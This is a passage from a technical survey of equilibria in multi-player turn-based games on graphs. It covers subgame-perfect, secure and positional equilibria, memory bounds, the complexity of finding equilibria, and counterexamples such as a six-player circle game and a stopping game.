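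For other ω-regular objectives, Ummels first translates the game into one with parity objectives. In a parity game each vertex carries a number, and a player wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Both sides of a two-player parity game have positional winning strategies, so the same procedure applies. In a parity game with n players, each player needs at most (n + 1) · |V| memory states to record whom to punish, if anyone, and where the token last was. A subgame-perfect equilibrium of a parity game can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the winner of a two-player parity game can be decided in polynomial time.

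The theorem also holds on infinite arenas with arbitrary Borel objectives. In this case, the proof unfolds the arena into a tree, so that each vertex has exactly one history, and continues the rounds through the ordinals until a round removes no edges. Martin's theorem guarantees determinacy at each stage.

### The price of credible threats

Finding some subgame-perfect equilibrium is easy for reachability and safety objectives, but finding one in which particular players win is harder than it is for Nash equilibria. *Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with ω-regular Boolean objectives* (Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues, 2018) proves that this constrained existence problem is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of objective, while the Nash version is NP-complete.

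A three-player game shows the main idea of the hardness proof. Ursula owns the starting vertex and moves to x or ¬x. Both lead to a vertex owned by Carl, who moves to "stop" or "pass", and the token then stays there. Ursula wants to reach "stop". Carl wants to reach x or "stop". Eve owns no vertex and wants to reach "pass". Can Eve win in an equilibrium?

In a Nash equilibrium, Ursula can move to x, which makes Carl a winner, and he then moves to "pass". Ursula loses, but she cannot gain by moving to ¬x if Carl also plans to pass there. This plan does not hurt him because the token never goes to ¬x.

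In a subgame-perfect equilibrium Eve always loses. After ¬x, Carl has not yet won, and his only chance of winning is to choose "stop". Ursula can rely on him to do so, so moving to ¬x guarantees her a win.

The game encodes the one-clause formula x, with Carl as the clause player. Eve wins in some Nash equilibrium because some value of x makes the formula true. She would win in a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if every value of x made it true.

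The full proof reuses the clause vertices from the reductions for Nash equilibria, where a clause player can stop the game and win. But Eve now chooses only the values of the existential variables, and Ursula chooses the values of the universal ones. A player whose clause is false must stop the game, which makes Ursula win. Eve therefore wins in some subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when she can make all clauses true whatever Ursula chooses. Deciding this for formulas with alternating quantifiers is PSPACE-complete.

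The extra difficulty comes from what happens after a player leaves the agreed play. For a Nash equilibrium, one path that avoids the losers' regions is enough, because the other players may punish a deviation in any way. For a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the response to each deviation must itself be an equilibrium, and it depends on which of the 2ⁿ possible sets of players has already won.

A debate between two players, Prover and Challenger, shows that polynomial memory is still enough for reachability. Prover proposes a play in which the required players win. Challenger picks a vertex on that play and a move from it to some successor. Prover answers with a play that continues from that successor, Challenger picks a departure from the new play, and so on. Prover loses if the player who departed loses the old play but wins the new one.

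Brihaye and colleagues show that Prover needs only the short looping plays that suffice for Nash equilibria. The debate can stop after polynomially many rounds. Players who have reached their targets stay winners, so the set of winners can grow at most n times. While it stays the same, there are at most n · |V| different challenges worth making. A computer can use polynomial memory to decide who wins a debate of polynomial length.

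The debate tests only one changed move at a time. This suffices for reachability, because a player who can win by deviating does so after finitely many moves, and at least one of those changes must by itself turn a loss into a win. It does not suffice for safety. Suppose a player owns a safe vertex with a loop and an edge to a forbidden vertex, and her strategy always takes that edge. Taking the loop once only delays her loss, while taking it forever would save her. Her strategy is not subgame-perfect, but it is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a profile that withstands every deviation that changes the moves after only finitely many histories. Brihaye and colleagues prove PSPACE-completeness for both concepts.

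Their results for other objectives confirm that the difficulty comes from having to remember who has already won. This is unnecessary if an objective depends only on what the token does infinitely often. A list of at most n · |V| + 1 looping plays then describes a weak equilibrium, and for co-Büchi and parity objectives the constrained problem for weak equilibria is NP-complete. For reachability and safety, such a short description cannot exist unless NP equals PSPACE. If the number of players is fixed, the problem for reachability takes polynomial time.

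### Where existence stops

The construction relies on each player either achieving her objective or failing to. A player who can guarantee a win cannot do better, so deleting her other moves does her no harm. With intermediate payoffs, this is no longer true, and an equilibrium may not exist.

In the following game, Players 1 and 2 take turns to stop the game or let it continue.

| Outcome | Payoff of Player 1 | Payoff of Player 2 |
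|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1/2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops | 0 | 1/2 |
| Nobody ever stops | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 would most like the game to go on forever, but if someone stops it, she would rather do it herself. Player 2 wants the game to end and would rather have Player 1 end it.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 stops at her first turn because Player 2 threatens to stop at every turn after that, but it has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose first that the players use pure strategies and that Player 2 plans to stop at some turn, and consider what happens if he waits instead.

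- If Player 1 is the next to stop, waiting gives him 1 instead of 1/2, so he should not have planned to stop.
- If he is the next to stop himself, Player 1 has a turn just before and would do better to stop there.
- If nobody ever stops, he would do better to stop at his next turn.

Each case contradicts subgame perfection, so Player 2 never plans to stop. Player 1 can then secure her best outcome by never stopping either. But if she does, Player 2 gets 0 and would do better to stop.

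Randomising does not help, as Ummels proves for essentially the same game, crediting the example to Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille, who published it in 2003.

If this probability is ever above 1/2, Player 1 does better by waiting forever than by stopping. Player 2 then gets less than 1/4 and should stop at once. If the probability is never above 1/2, Player 2 must have infinitely many turns at which he stops with positive probability. Before each of these turns, Player 1 should stop for certain, because waiting would give her less than 1/2. But then Player 2 should never risk stopping, since he gets 1 if he waits for her.

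The payoffs of 1/2 can come from a coin toss. If Player 2 stops, Player 1 loses and a fair coin decides whether Player 2 wins. If Player 1 stops, Player 2 wins and the coin decides whether Player 1 also wins. Player 2 now has a reachability objective and Player 1 a safety objective. Games with these objectives always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium when there are no chance moves, so adding chance moves is enough to make it disappear. Ummels shows that every finite turn-based game with chance moves and ω-regular objectives still has a pure Nash equilibrium.

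Le Roux (2015), in *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy*, shows that for a large class of games this pattern of preferences is the main obstacle. The difference hierarchy consists of sets of plays built from open sets by repeatedly taking differences. It lies low among the Borel sets, but it contains all reachability and safety objectives. Le Roux considers games in which, for each outcome, the plays leading to it form such a set, and in which every player ranks the outcomes without ties. Every game with the given rankings has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold:

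- No player has an infinite sequence of better and better outcomes.
- There are no two players a and b and outcomes x, y and z such that a ranks them z < y < x and b ranks them x < z < y.

The stopping game violates the second condition, with x for "nobody stops", y for "Player 1 stops" and z for "Player 2 stops". A player who only wins or loses cannot strictly rank three outcomes, so this pattern never arises in the games of the previous sections. If ties are allowed, the characterisation still holds for two players but fails for three. The obstacle comes more from the preferences than from the complexity of the objectives, since the stopping game uses only open and closed sets.

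Le Roux reports a two-player game with a similar pattern of preferences that lacks even an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. For small enough ε, every strategy profile lets some player gain more than ε by deviating after some history, even if the players randomise. For games in which players rank the sets of vertices that the token visits infinitely often, Paul and Simon show that an algorithm can decide whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists and compute one if it does.

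Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a game with numerical payoffs still has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the payoffs are continuous, meaning that two plays that agree for long enough have nearly equal payoffs. The stopping game violates this condition, because stopping after a million turns gives Player 1 at most 1/2, while never stopping gives her 1.

The payoffs of players who want to reach their targets as soon as possible do satisfy this condition if a play that takes k steps is worth 1/(k + 1) and one that never arrives is worth 0. A very late arrival is then worth almost nothing. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues proved in *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012) that a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists in these games.

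## How simple can the equilibrium strategies be?

In a two-player reachability or safety game, both sides have positional winning strategies. Equilibria built from threats usually need memory, because each player has to follow the agreed play and remember who departed from it. We can measure this memory by the number of states in a finite-state machine that carries out the strategy. The machine reads each vertex that the token visits, updates its state, and picks the next move from its state and the current vertex. A positional strategy needs only one state. Brihaye and colleagues argue that the number of states matters because real agents have limited resources and cannot carry out very complicated strategies.

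Some threats need no memory. In the three-player example, the equilibrium with outcome a, c, u, u, … uses one fixed move at each vertex. Alluwaym and colleagues prove that if the players only want some equilibrium, they never need memory as long as they may randomise. Without randomisation, memory can be necessary.

### Six players in a circle

Six players, a, b, c, d, e and f, stand in a circle in clockwise order. Whoever has the token hands it to one of her two neighbours. A player's neighbourhood is her own vertex and the two next to it. Players a, c and e want the token to leave their neighbourhood at least once, while b, d and f want it never to leave theirs. For example, player a's objective is Reach({c, d, e}), and player b's is Safe({a, b, c}).

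A positional strategy in this game is just a direction. Alluwaym and colleagues show that no choice of six directions is a Nash equilibrium from every vertex. The proof has two cases, depending on what the three reachability players do.

Suppose first that they all pass in the same direction, say anticlockwise, so that a passes to f, c to b and e to d. Player b must then pass to c, who passes the token back. If he passed to a instead, she would send it on to f, outside his neighbourhood. For the same reason, d passes to e, and f passes to a. But then a loses from her own vertex, because she and f pass the token back and forth forever. She would win by passing it to b, because he would pass it on to c.

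Otherwise, two reachability players pass to the same safety player. Say that a and c both pass to b, and that e passes to f. (The case where e passes to d is the mirror image.) Player f must pass the token back to e, since a would pass it on to b. Player d loses from his own vertex whichever way he passes, so he can choose either.

- If d passes to c, player e loses from her own vertex, because f always returns the token. She would win by passing to d, who hands it on to c.
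- If d passes to e, the outcome depends on b, who wins either way. If b passes to a, then a loses from her vertex, but she would win by passing to f, who hands the token on to e. If b passes to c, then c loses from her vertex, but she would win by passing to d, who also hands it on to e.

In every case some player gains by changing direction, so no positional profile is an equilibrium from all six vertices.

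For each starting vertex, there is a positional equilibrium. When the token starts at b, for instance, one equilibrium has b pass to c, c pass to b, and d pass to c. The token then moves between b and c forever. Players d and f lose immediately, and player c cannot win, since both her neighbours return the token to her. But no single set of directions works for every starting vertex. Alluwaym and colleagues turn this into a game without a positional subgame-perfect equilibrium by adding a starting vertex from which a seventh player can send the token to any of the six.

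### Randomising instead of remembering

The circle has a simple equilibrium in which every player tosses a fair coin to choose a direction. The token then visits every vertex with probability 1, so the reachability players win. Player b can't prevent this, because each time he passes the token to a or c, it leaves his neighbourhood with probability 1/2, and so with probability 1 it eventually leaves.

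In Grädel's example with three vertices in a row, the player can use randomness instead of memory. If she tosses a coin at each visit to the middle vertex, she visits both ends infinitely often with probability 1.

Alluwaym and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm for any mixture of reachability and safety objectives. It relies on leaf components, which are sets of vertices that the token can never leave and within which it can get from any vertex to any other. The algorithm goes through the vertices one at a time, fixing the move at each and recording who wins from there.

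1. Pick a leaf component C among the unsettled vertices. Check whether there is a safety player who would lose if everybody moved at random in C, but who can force the token to stay in her safe set from some vertices of C. If so, fix her positional winning strategy at those vertices, delete her other edges there, and start this step again. If there is no such player, let everybody move uniformly at random in C. The winners are the reachability players with a target in C and the safety players for whom all of C is safe.
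2. If a player owns an unsettled vertex with an edge to a settled vertex from which she wins, fix that move.
3. If one of her edges leads to a settled vertex from which she loses, and she has another edge, delete the losing one.
4. If an unsettled vertex has only one edge left and it leads to a settled vertex, fix that move.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no unsettled vertex has an edge to a settled one. If unsettled vertices remain, the algorithm returns to step 1, because deleting edges may have created new leaf components.

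The game in which two players pass the token back and forth because leaving the cycle would let the opponent win illustrates this. The two targets are leaf components, so the algorithm processes them first. Each player's edge out of the cycle leads to a vertex from which she loses, so step 3 deletes it. The cycle is now a leaf component with one outgoing edge at each vertex, so the token circles forever.

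In one of the safety examples, Player 4 owns a vertex from which she can move either to a vertex that is safe for her or to one that is not. Random play would eventually take the token to the unsafe vertex, so Step 1 fixes her safe move before any player randomises. The leaf component shrinks to two vertices, both safe for Players 2 and 4, who win there.

Each step settles a vertex or deletes an edge, so the algorithm takes at most |V| + m steps on an arena with m edges and runs in polynomial time. It produces a memoryless profile in which each player wins with probability 0 or 1 from each vertex.

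### Why the result is an equilibrium

The proof shows that, once a vertex is settled, no player can gain by deviating from there, whatever the algorithm does later.

When everybody moves at random in a leaf component, no losing player can gain by deviating. A losing reachability player has no target in the component, so she cannot win by staying inside. A losing safety player cannot win by staying inside either. If she could force the token to stay safe from some vertex of the component, step 1 would have fixed her strategy. She therefore has no such vertex, and by determinacy the whole component lies in the other players' attractor of her unsafe vertices. Their random moves follow the attractor strategy for long enough with positive probability, and they get infinitely many chances, so the token reaches an unsafe vertex with probability 1. A loser could also leave the component by one of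 her deleted edges. Step 3 deleted these edges because they lead to settled vertices from which she loses, and the proof has already shown that she cannot gain by deviating from there.

At vertices settled by step 2, the owner gets the best result she can. At those settled by step 4, all her moves lead to vertices from which she loses. No other player moves there, so a player can gain by deviating only if she could already gain from the next vertex.

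The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium from every vertex, and it is also subgame-perfect. Since no strategy uses memory, the players continue after any history as if the game had just begun at the history's last vertex, except that some players may already have won or lost for good. Those players cannot gain by deviating.

In this construction, unlike those in the previous sections, the other players do not punish a player who deviates. They keep using the same probabilities. Two-player winning strategies appear only in step 1, where they protect safety players from random play.

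The algorithm also handles Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, but not all ω-regular objectives. Alluwaym and colleagues give a two-player game that has no memoryless equilibrium, even if the players may randomise. Player 1 repeatedly chooses between vertices a and b, and Player 2 between c and d. If the token visits all four vertices infinitely often, both players lose. If it visits only three infinitely often, the player who keeps to one choice wins. If it visits only two infinitely often, Player 1 wins for {a, c} and {b, d}, and Player 2 wins for {a, d} and {b, c}. With memoryless strategies, if both players randomise, either can win by switching to a single choice. If only one randomises, she can win by switching to the right single choice. If neither randomises, the loser can win by switching to the other vertex.

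Turn-based games with chance moves may have no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even when the objectives are simple. Alluwaym and colleagues cite examples, including one in which every player has a safety objective and one in which every player has a reachability objective.

### Kehagias's argument for positional equilibria

Kehagias argues in *A Note on the Nash Equilibria of Some Multi-Player Reachability / Safety Games* (2018, journal version 2022) that positional equilibria always exist in games that end as soon as the token enters any player's target or unsafe set. The circle doesn't contradict this claim, because each of its vertices is a target for some player, so under this rule the game would end at its starting vertex.

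The proof first turns the game into a discounted game, in which a payoff counts for less the later it comes. If the token enters player i's set after t moves, she gets γᵗ if she wanted to reach the set and −γᵗ if she wanted to avoid it, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the game never ends, everybody gets 0. Arlington Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted game with finitely many states and moves has a memoryless equilibrium, possibly randomised. Kehagias takes this equilibrium and replaces each random choice with a single move that is best for the player who makes it, choosing arbitrarily if several are equally good. The last step, from discounted payoffs back to winning and losing, is sound, since a loser who could win by deviating could also raise her discounted payoff.

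The replacement step has a gap, because a player may be indifferent between two moves that give another player different payoffs. Suppose that γ = 1/2 and that Player 1 owns x, from which she can move to y or z. From z, the token reaches her target after three more moves. Player 2 owns y and can move to Player 1's target or to a vertex whose only outgoing edge is a loop. He cannot reach his own target, so he gets 0 either way, and he tosses a fair coin. Player 1 expects ½ · γ² = 1/8 from moving to y and gets γ⁴ = 1/16 from moving to z, so she moves to y, and this is an equilibrium. If we replace Player 2's coin toss with the move to the loop, Player 1 never reaches her target, although she would reach it by moving to z, so the strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

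Choosing the other move at y would have preserved the equilibrium, so the example refutes the step but not the theorem. In some other discounted games, however, no choice works. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a game with two states and γ = 3/4. Player 1 moves in state 1 and Player 2 in state 2. Each can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other, with the following rewards.

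| State | Move | Reward of Player 1 | Reward of Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | send | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | keep | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | send | 0 | 0 |

If Player 2 keeps, Player 1 prefers to send, because she then gets 3 in every later turn. If Player 1 sends, Player 2 prefers to send too, to collect 3 repeatedly. If Player 2 sends, Player 1 never gets anything in state 2 and prefers to keep. If Player 1 keeps, Player 2 gets nothing in state 1 and prefers to keep. These preferences form a cycle, so the game has no positional equilibrium. In its only memoryless equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player is then indifferent between sending and keeping, but only as long as the other keeps randomising.

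Kehagias's replacement step does not use the special form of the payoffs, so if it were valid, it would also produce a positional equilibrium in this game. Zinkevich and colleagues also found that as many as 5% of the randomly generated turn-taking games they tested, which had two to five states, had no positional equilibrium.

They propose cyclic equilibria as an alternative to randomising. The players repeat a fixed sequence of memoryless profiles, whatever anyone has done. Each player needs a clock but does not need to remember who deviated.

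### Positional equilibria when targets are absorbing

Alluwaym and colleagues prove the win-or-lose version of Kehagias's theorem directly. They assume that all target and unsafe vertices are absorbing, meaning that the token stays there once it arrives. A leaf component is then either a single absorbing vertex or contains no target or unsafe vertices. In the second case, the safety players win and the reachability players lose however the token moves within the component. The players can therefore fix any edge at each vertex instead of randomising. The algorithm then gives a positional profile that is a subgame-perfect equilibrium from every vertex, whereas Kehagias claims only a Nash equilibrium.

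The algorithm avoids the gap by deciding the moves in a different order. In the example with x, y and z, it chooses the move at y before the move at x. Player 2's choice at y is still arbitrary, but Player 1 now responds to it. If he chooses the loop, she goes to z and wins.

This proof does not cover Kehagias's discounted version, in which players also care how long the game lasts.

The restriction to winning and losing is important. In *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games* (2025), Boros, Gurvich and Makino consider players who rank the vertices where a game can end, with all infinite plays counting as one further outcome. In these games, a positional equilibrium always exists for two players but may not exist for more. They prove that one exists if each player controls only one vertex, or if there are at most three end vertices and every player prefers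 any ending to playing forever. It is open whether this preference is enough when there are more end vertices. *A counterexample to conjecture "Catch 22"* (2024) gives a three-player game with only two end vertices and no positional equilibrium, but that game distinguishes three kinds of infinite play, and some players prefer certain cycles to certain endings.

### Memory for choosing the winners

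The algorithm of Alluwaym and colleagues does not let us choose who wins. If we require particular players to win, the players may need memory even if they can randomise.

*Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2023) gives a four-player example in which each Player i wants to reach tᵢ.

| Vertex | Owner | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Player 1 | v₁, t₂ |
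| v₁ | Player 3 | v₀, v₂, v₃ |
| v₂ | Player 4 | v₁, t₁, v₃ |
| v₃ | Player 1 | t₃, t₄ |
| t₁ | no choice | v₂ |

Once the token reaches t₂, t₃ or t₄, it stays there. From v₀, Players 1 and 2 can both win if the token goes through v₁ and v₂ to t₁, then back the same way to v₀ and on to t₂.

Player 1 needs memory for two reasons. She has to move to v₁ on her first visit to v₀ and to t₂ on her second. She also has to remember who sent the token to v₃, if it gets there, because she must move to t₄ if Player 3 sent it and to t₃ if Player 4 did. Randomising at v₃ does not help, because it gives at least one of Players 3 and 4 a positive chance of winning and therefore a reason to deviate.

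Without this requirement, the algorithm of Alluwaym and colleagues finds an equilibrium that needs no memory. If the algorithm fixes the move from v₃ to t₃, Player 3 sends the token there and wins alone. If it fixes the move from v₃ to t₄ instead, the token circles between v₀ and v₁ and nobody wins.

Main proves that for every Nash equilibrium of a reachability game with n players, there is another with the same winners in which no strategy needs more than n² memory states. This bound does not depend on the size of the arena and holds even if the arena is infinite. The usual threat strategies store the whole agreed play, which may pass through many vertices. Main's strategies store only two things:

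- The current segment. Main first shortens the agreed play and then cuts it where players reach their targets for the first time. No vertex occurs twice within a finite segment, so the current vertex determines the next move.
- The losing player who moved last. When the token leaves the vertices of the current segment, the machines stop updating this record, which now names the player who departed. The others use their coalition strategy against her until the token returns to the segment.

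If a player departs but the token stays among the vertices of the segment, the others ignore the departure and continue along the segment from wherever the token is. All vertices on the agreed play lie outside every loser's winning region, so a loser who only moves the token among them never reaches her target. If a winner departs, the machines may record the wrong player, but a winner has nothing to gain by departing.

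The number of states is at most the number of losers times the number of segments, where we count either number as one if it is zero. The example has two losers and two segments, so four states are enough. If everybody wins or nobody does, n states are enough.

Safety objectives allow a new kind of deviation, in which a player may profit by circling within a segment forever to avoid a vertex at its end. Main therefore replaces the agreed play with one that enters a loop at the first opportunity, which can only increase the set of winners. A player may also profit from leaving the segment to bypass an unsafe vertex and then returning. Once a player leaves, the others must therefore punish that player for the rest of the game, which takes extra states. The bound becomes n² + 2n, and everyone who won in the original equilibrium still wins.

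For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, no bound on memory can depend on the number of players alone. Main constructs two-player arenas with 2p + 2 vertices in which Player 2 needs at least p memory states to win in an equilibrium.

### Players with the same kind of objective

The six-player circle mixes reachability and safety objectives, and it becomes easy if all the players have the same kind. If they all want the token to leave their neighbourhoods, they can all pass it clockwise, and everybody wins. If they all want it to stay, they can form three pairs and pass it back and forth within each pair. Both profiles are equilibria from every vertex.

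Alluwaym and colleagues leave open whether games in which all players have reachability objectives, or all have safety objectives, always have a positional Nash equilibrium from a given vertex, one that works from every vertex, or a positional subgame-perfect equilibrium.

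## What other multi-player questions reduce to determined two-player games?

A coalition game sets one player against all the others, but the proof that it is determined works for any division of the players into two sides, and for objectives that no single player holds. We can therefore use two-player determinacy to find out what any group of players can force. With small changes, the same method applies to players who rank many outcomes or want to win quickly, and to arenas with chance moves.

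### What a group of players can force

Let A be a set of players and let B be the set of all the others. For an objective Ω, write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Ω if the members of A have strategies with which every play satisfies Ω, whatever the members of B do. If we merge A into one player and B into another, we get a two-player game on the same arena. When Ω is a reachability or safety objective, this game is determined, so at every vertex

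⟨⟨A⟩⟩Ω fails if and only if ⟨⟨B⟩⟩(not Ω) holds.

In the three-player example, the token starts at a, where Player 1 moves it to b or c. Player 2 can move it from b to d or w, and Player 3 can move it from c to u or w. No player can force the token to w alone, but any two can. Players 1 and 2 take it through b, Players 1 and 3 take it through c, and if Players 2 and 3 cooperate, whichever of them gets the token moves it to w. By the duality, any two players can also keep the token away from w, since the third cannot force it there alone. In effect, a majority of the players decides whether the token reaches w.

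Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman made these operators part of alternating-time temporal logic in a 2002 paper. Its formulas combine ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with phrases such as "at the next step", "always" and "until". A second operator, ⟦A⟧φ, means that A cannot prevent φ, or "not ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(not φ)". In a turn-based game, ⟦A⟧φ is equivalent to ⟨⟨B⟩⟩φ, where B is the set of all other players, so B can force whatever A cannot prevent. If players move at the same time, ⟨⟨B⟩⟩φ still implies ⟦A⟧φ, but the converse can fail.

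Formulas can also be nested. For example, "Player 1 can make sure that, at the next step, Player 2 can force a visit to w" is true at a, because Player 1 can move to b. This does not mean Player 1 can force a visit to w, since Player 2 may choose not to. A program evaluates a nested formula from the inside out. It first marks the vertices from which Player 2 can force a visit to w, then uses the marked vertices as Player 1's target for the next step. Each operator needs at most one attractor computation, so the running time is proportional to the size of the arena times the length of the formula.

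### Turning a ranking into win-or-lose games

Players often care about more than two outcomes. Suppose a player gets 2 points if the token visits a set T₂, 1 point if it visits only T₁, and 0 points otherwise. We can find how many points she can guarantee from each starting vertex by computing the attractors for two win-or-lose games against the coalition. Her objective is Reach(T₁ ∪ T₂) in the first game, where she needs at least 1 point, and Reach(T₂) in the second, where she needs 2 points.

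Le Roux and Pauly (2018), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, turn this device into a general theorem. Each play has an outcome, and each player ranks the outcomes, possibly with ties. For every player and every threshold, there is a coalition game that she wins if the outcome is at least that good. Suppose that all these games are determined, after every history. Then the original game has a pure Nash equilibrium if two further conditions hold:

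- After every history, each player has a strategy that secures the best threshold she can hope to secure. It is not enough to have strategies that come ever closer to it.
- If the threshold a player can secure rises infinitely often along a play, the outcome of that play meets all of these thresholds.

If a game has finitely many outcomes, both conditions hold because a threshold can rise only finitely often. By Martin's theorem, such a game therefore has an equilibrium whenever the plays leading to each outcome form a Borel set.

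In the proof, every player uses a strategy that secures her best threshold after every history. If a player deviates, the others can keep her from getting anything better, because the threshold games are determined.

With infinitely many outcomes, the first condition can fail even if there is only one player. The lone player who can always lower her cost by staying longer at A, for example, has no best threshold to secure. Le Roux and Pauly show that this pattern is the essential obstacle. Their condition concerns plays that a player could leave at infinitely many of her turns, with each exit better for her than the one before. She must prefer the play itself to all these exits. If the outcomes depend on the play in a Borel way, the condition holds exactly when there is an equilibrium in every game obtained by deleting moves so that finitely many remain after each history.

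A single game can violate the condition and still have an equilibrium. For example, if the lone player can also choose a cost of 0 at the start, doing so is an equilibrium.

When payoffs are numbers with an upper bound, we can rule out infinite sequences of improvements by rounding. We sort the payoffs into intervals of length ε and treat payoffs in the same interval as equal. The rounded game therefore has an equilibrium, and no player can gain more than ε by deviating from it in the original game. The argument works for countably many players.

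Determinacy gives an equilibrium, but the players may all prefer another outcome. In another of Le Roux and Pauly's examples, Player 2 can end the game with outcome z or let Player 1 choose between x and y. Player 1 prefers x to y and y to z, while Player 2 prefers y to z and z to x. Player 1 would choose x, so Player 2 ends the game with z, although both prefer y to z.

The same pattern of preferences left the stopping game without a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Le Roux and Pauly prove that, if players rank outcomes without ties, Le Roux's two conditions on preferences are also necessary and sufficient for every game with the given rankings to have a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The same conditions guarantee a strong equilibrium, from which no coalition can deviate to the benefit of all its members.

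### Reaching a target as soon as possible

*On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives* (Brihaye, Bruyère and De Pril, 2012) studies players who care about time. A player with a reachability objective wants to reach her target in as few steps as possible. A player with a safety objective wants to stay in her safe set forever, or for as long as possible if she can't.

An equilibrium of the win-or-lose game may no longer be an equilibrium when players count steps. Suppose only Player 1 has a choice. From A, she can send the token to B and then C, or to D and then E. Her target is {B, E}, and Player 2's is {C}. In the win-or-lose game, going through D is an equilibrium because she wins either way. If she counts steps, she has to go to B, which she reaches in one step, while E takes two. Player 2 then reaches his target as well.

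The thresholds are now of the form "within k steps". For a player with a reachability objective, the rank of a vertex is the number of steps in which she can force the token into her target, so one attractor computation solves all her threshold games. For a player with a safety objective, we compute the coalition's attractor of her unsafe vertices. The rank of a vertex is then the number of steps for which she can stay safe, and from a vertex without a rank she can stay safe forever.

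These numbers replace the winning regions in the test for equilibrium outcomes, as they already did for reachability players. Whenever the play visits a vertex that a safety player controls, before reaching an unsafe vertex, it must then stay safe for at least as many steps as she can guarantee from that vertex. If she can guarantee k steps from v, the coalition can limit her to at most k − 1 further steps from any successor of v, so she gains nothing by deviating.

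Brihaye and colleagues prove that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in finite-memory strategies, even if some players have reachability objectives and others have safety objectives. They also prove that when all players have reachability objectives, any equilibrium can be turned into a finite-memory one in which the same players reach their targets. Finite-memory equilibria also exist if each edge has a non-negative price for each player and the players minimise their total price instead of the number of steps.

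One of their examples shows why memory is needed. The token starts at A. Player 1 owns A and can move the token to B or D. Player 2 owns B and can move it to A or C. From C and D, the token always returns to A. Player 1 wants to reach C, and Player 2 wants to reach D.

Neither player can force a visit to their target, because Player 2 can always return the token from B to A, and Player 1 can always move from A to B. Both can succeed if the token goes from A to D, back to A, and then through B to C. Player 2 then reaches D after one step and Player 1 reaches C after four. Player 1 would rather go straight through B and reach C after two steps, but Player 2 threatens to return the token from B to A until it has visited D. Both players need memory, because Player 1 has to leave A in different directions on her first and second visits, and Player 2 has to know whether the token has visited D.

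### Secure equilibria

This equilibrium depends on Player 2's goodwill. Once the token has visited D, nothing that happens later affects him, so he could return the token from B to A forever, and Player 1 would never reach C. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not exclude this deviation, because Player 2 does not gain from it.

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński introduced secure equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in which no player can switch to a strategy that leaves her own payoff unchanged, makes at least one other player worse off, and makes nobody better off. Designers of systems with several components can treat such an equilibrium as a contract, because a component that deviates without lowering its own payoff cannot harm another component unless a third one benefits.

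In the example, no secure equilibrium lets both players reach their targets. In one secure equilibrium, Player 1 always moves from A to B and Player 2 always moves back, so neither reaches their target. Neither player can improve their own result or make the other's worse by changing strategy.

The condition that the deviation makes nobody better off matters when there are three or more players. Suppose that Player 1 alone chooses between payoffs of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) for the three players. Whichever she chooses, she can switch without lowering her own payoff and make one of the other players worse off. If we prohibited every such switch, this game would have no equilibrium. Under the definition above, both choices are secure equilibria, because each switch also makes someone better off.

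By 2012, secure equilibria were known to exist in two-player games where players count steps. Brihaye and colleagues described the case of three or more players as open, although they gave an algorithm that decides whether a particular game has a secure equilibrium. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (De Pril, Flesch and colleagues, 2014) shows that one always exists for any number of players, both in win-or-lose games with Borel objectives and in games where players count steps.

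The proof for win-or-lose games changes the payoffs so that each player also prefers the others to lose. In a game with n players, each player gets 1 point if she wins, minus 1/(2n) for every other player who wins. The deductions add up to less than 1/2, so her own win always matters more than the others' results. The new game has finitely many payoffs, so its threshold games are determined and it has a Nash equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose a player could deviate in a way that harmed somebody, helped nobody and left her own result unchanged. There would then be fewer other winners and her new payoff would rise, which is impossible in an equilibrium, so the equilibrium is secure.

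This argument does not work directly for players who count steps, since they have infinitely many possible payoffs. De Pril and colleagues instead repeatedly delete every move that lowers the payoff the player making it can guarantee, much as Ummels does for subgame-perfect equilibria. Among the remaining strategy profiles, they choose one with the lowest total payoff and then add threats. A deviation cannot lower the total further, so a player who keeps her own payoff can hurt another player only by helping someone else. The result is therefore a secure equilibrium.

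For step-counting games, the result also gives an algorithm that computes a secure equilibrium using exponential memory. In this equilibrium, every player who reaches her target does so within 2n · |V| steps. Brihaye and colleagues had proved that, for two players, an equilibrium can be both secure and subgame-perfect. De Pril and colleagues left open whether this extends to more players.

Le Roux and Pauly obtain the win-or-lose result by changing the rankings instead of the payoffs, so that each player breaks ties in favour of outcomes that hurt others. They also show why infinitely many outcomes are a problem. A player who always gets 0 is indifferent between the payoff pairs (0, 1), (0, 1/2), (0, 1/3) and so on, but if she prefers to hurt her opponent, each pair in this infinite sequence is better for her than the one before.

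### Chance moves

Some games have chance vertices, which belong to no player and from which the token moves according to fixed probabilities. Even a game between two opposed players may then have no sure winner. For example, if the token starts at a chance vertex and moves with probability 1/2 to the target and otherwise to a vertex where it stays forever, neither player has a strategy that always wins.

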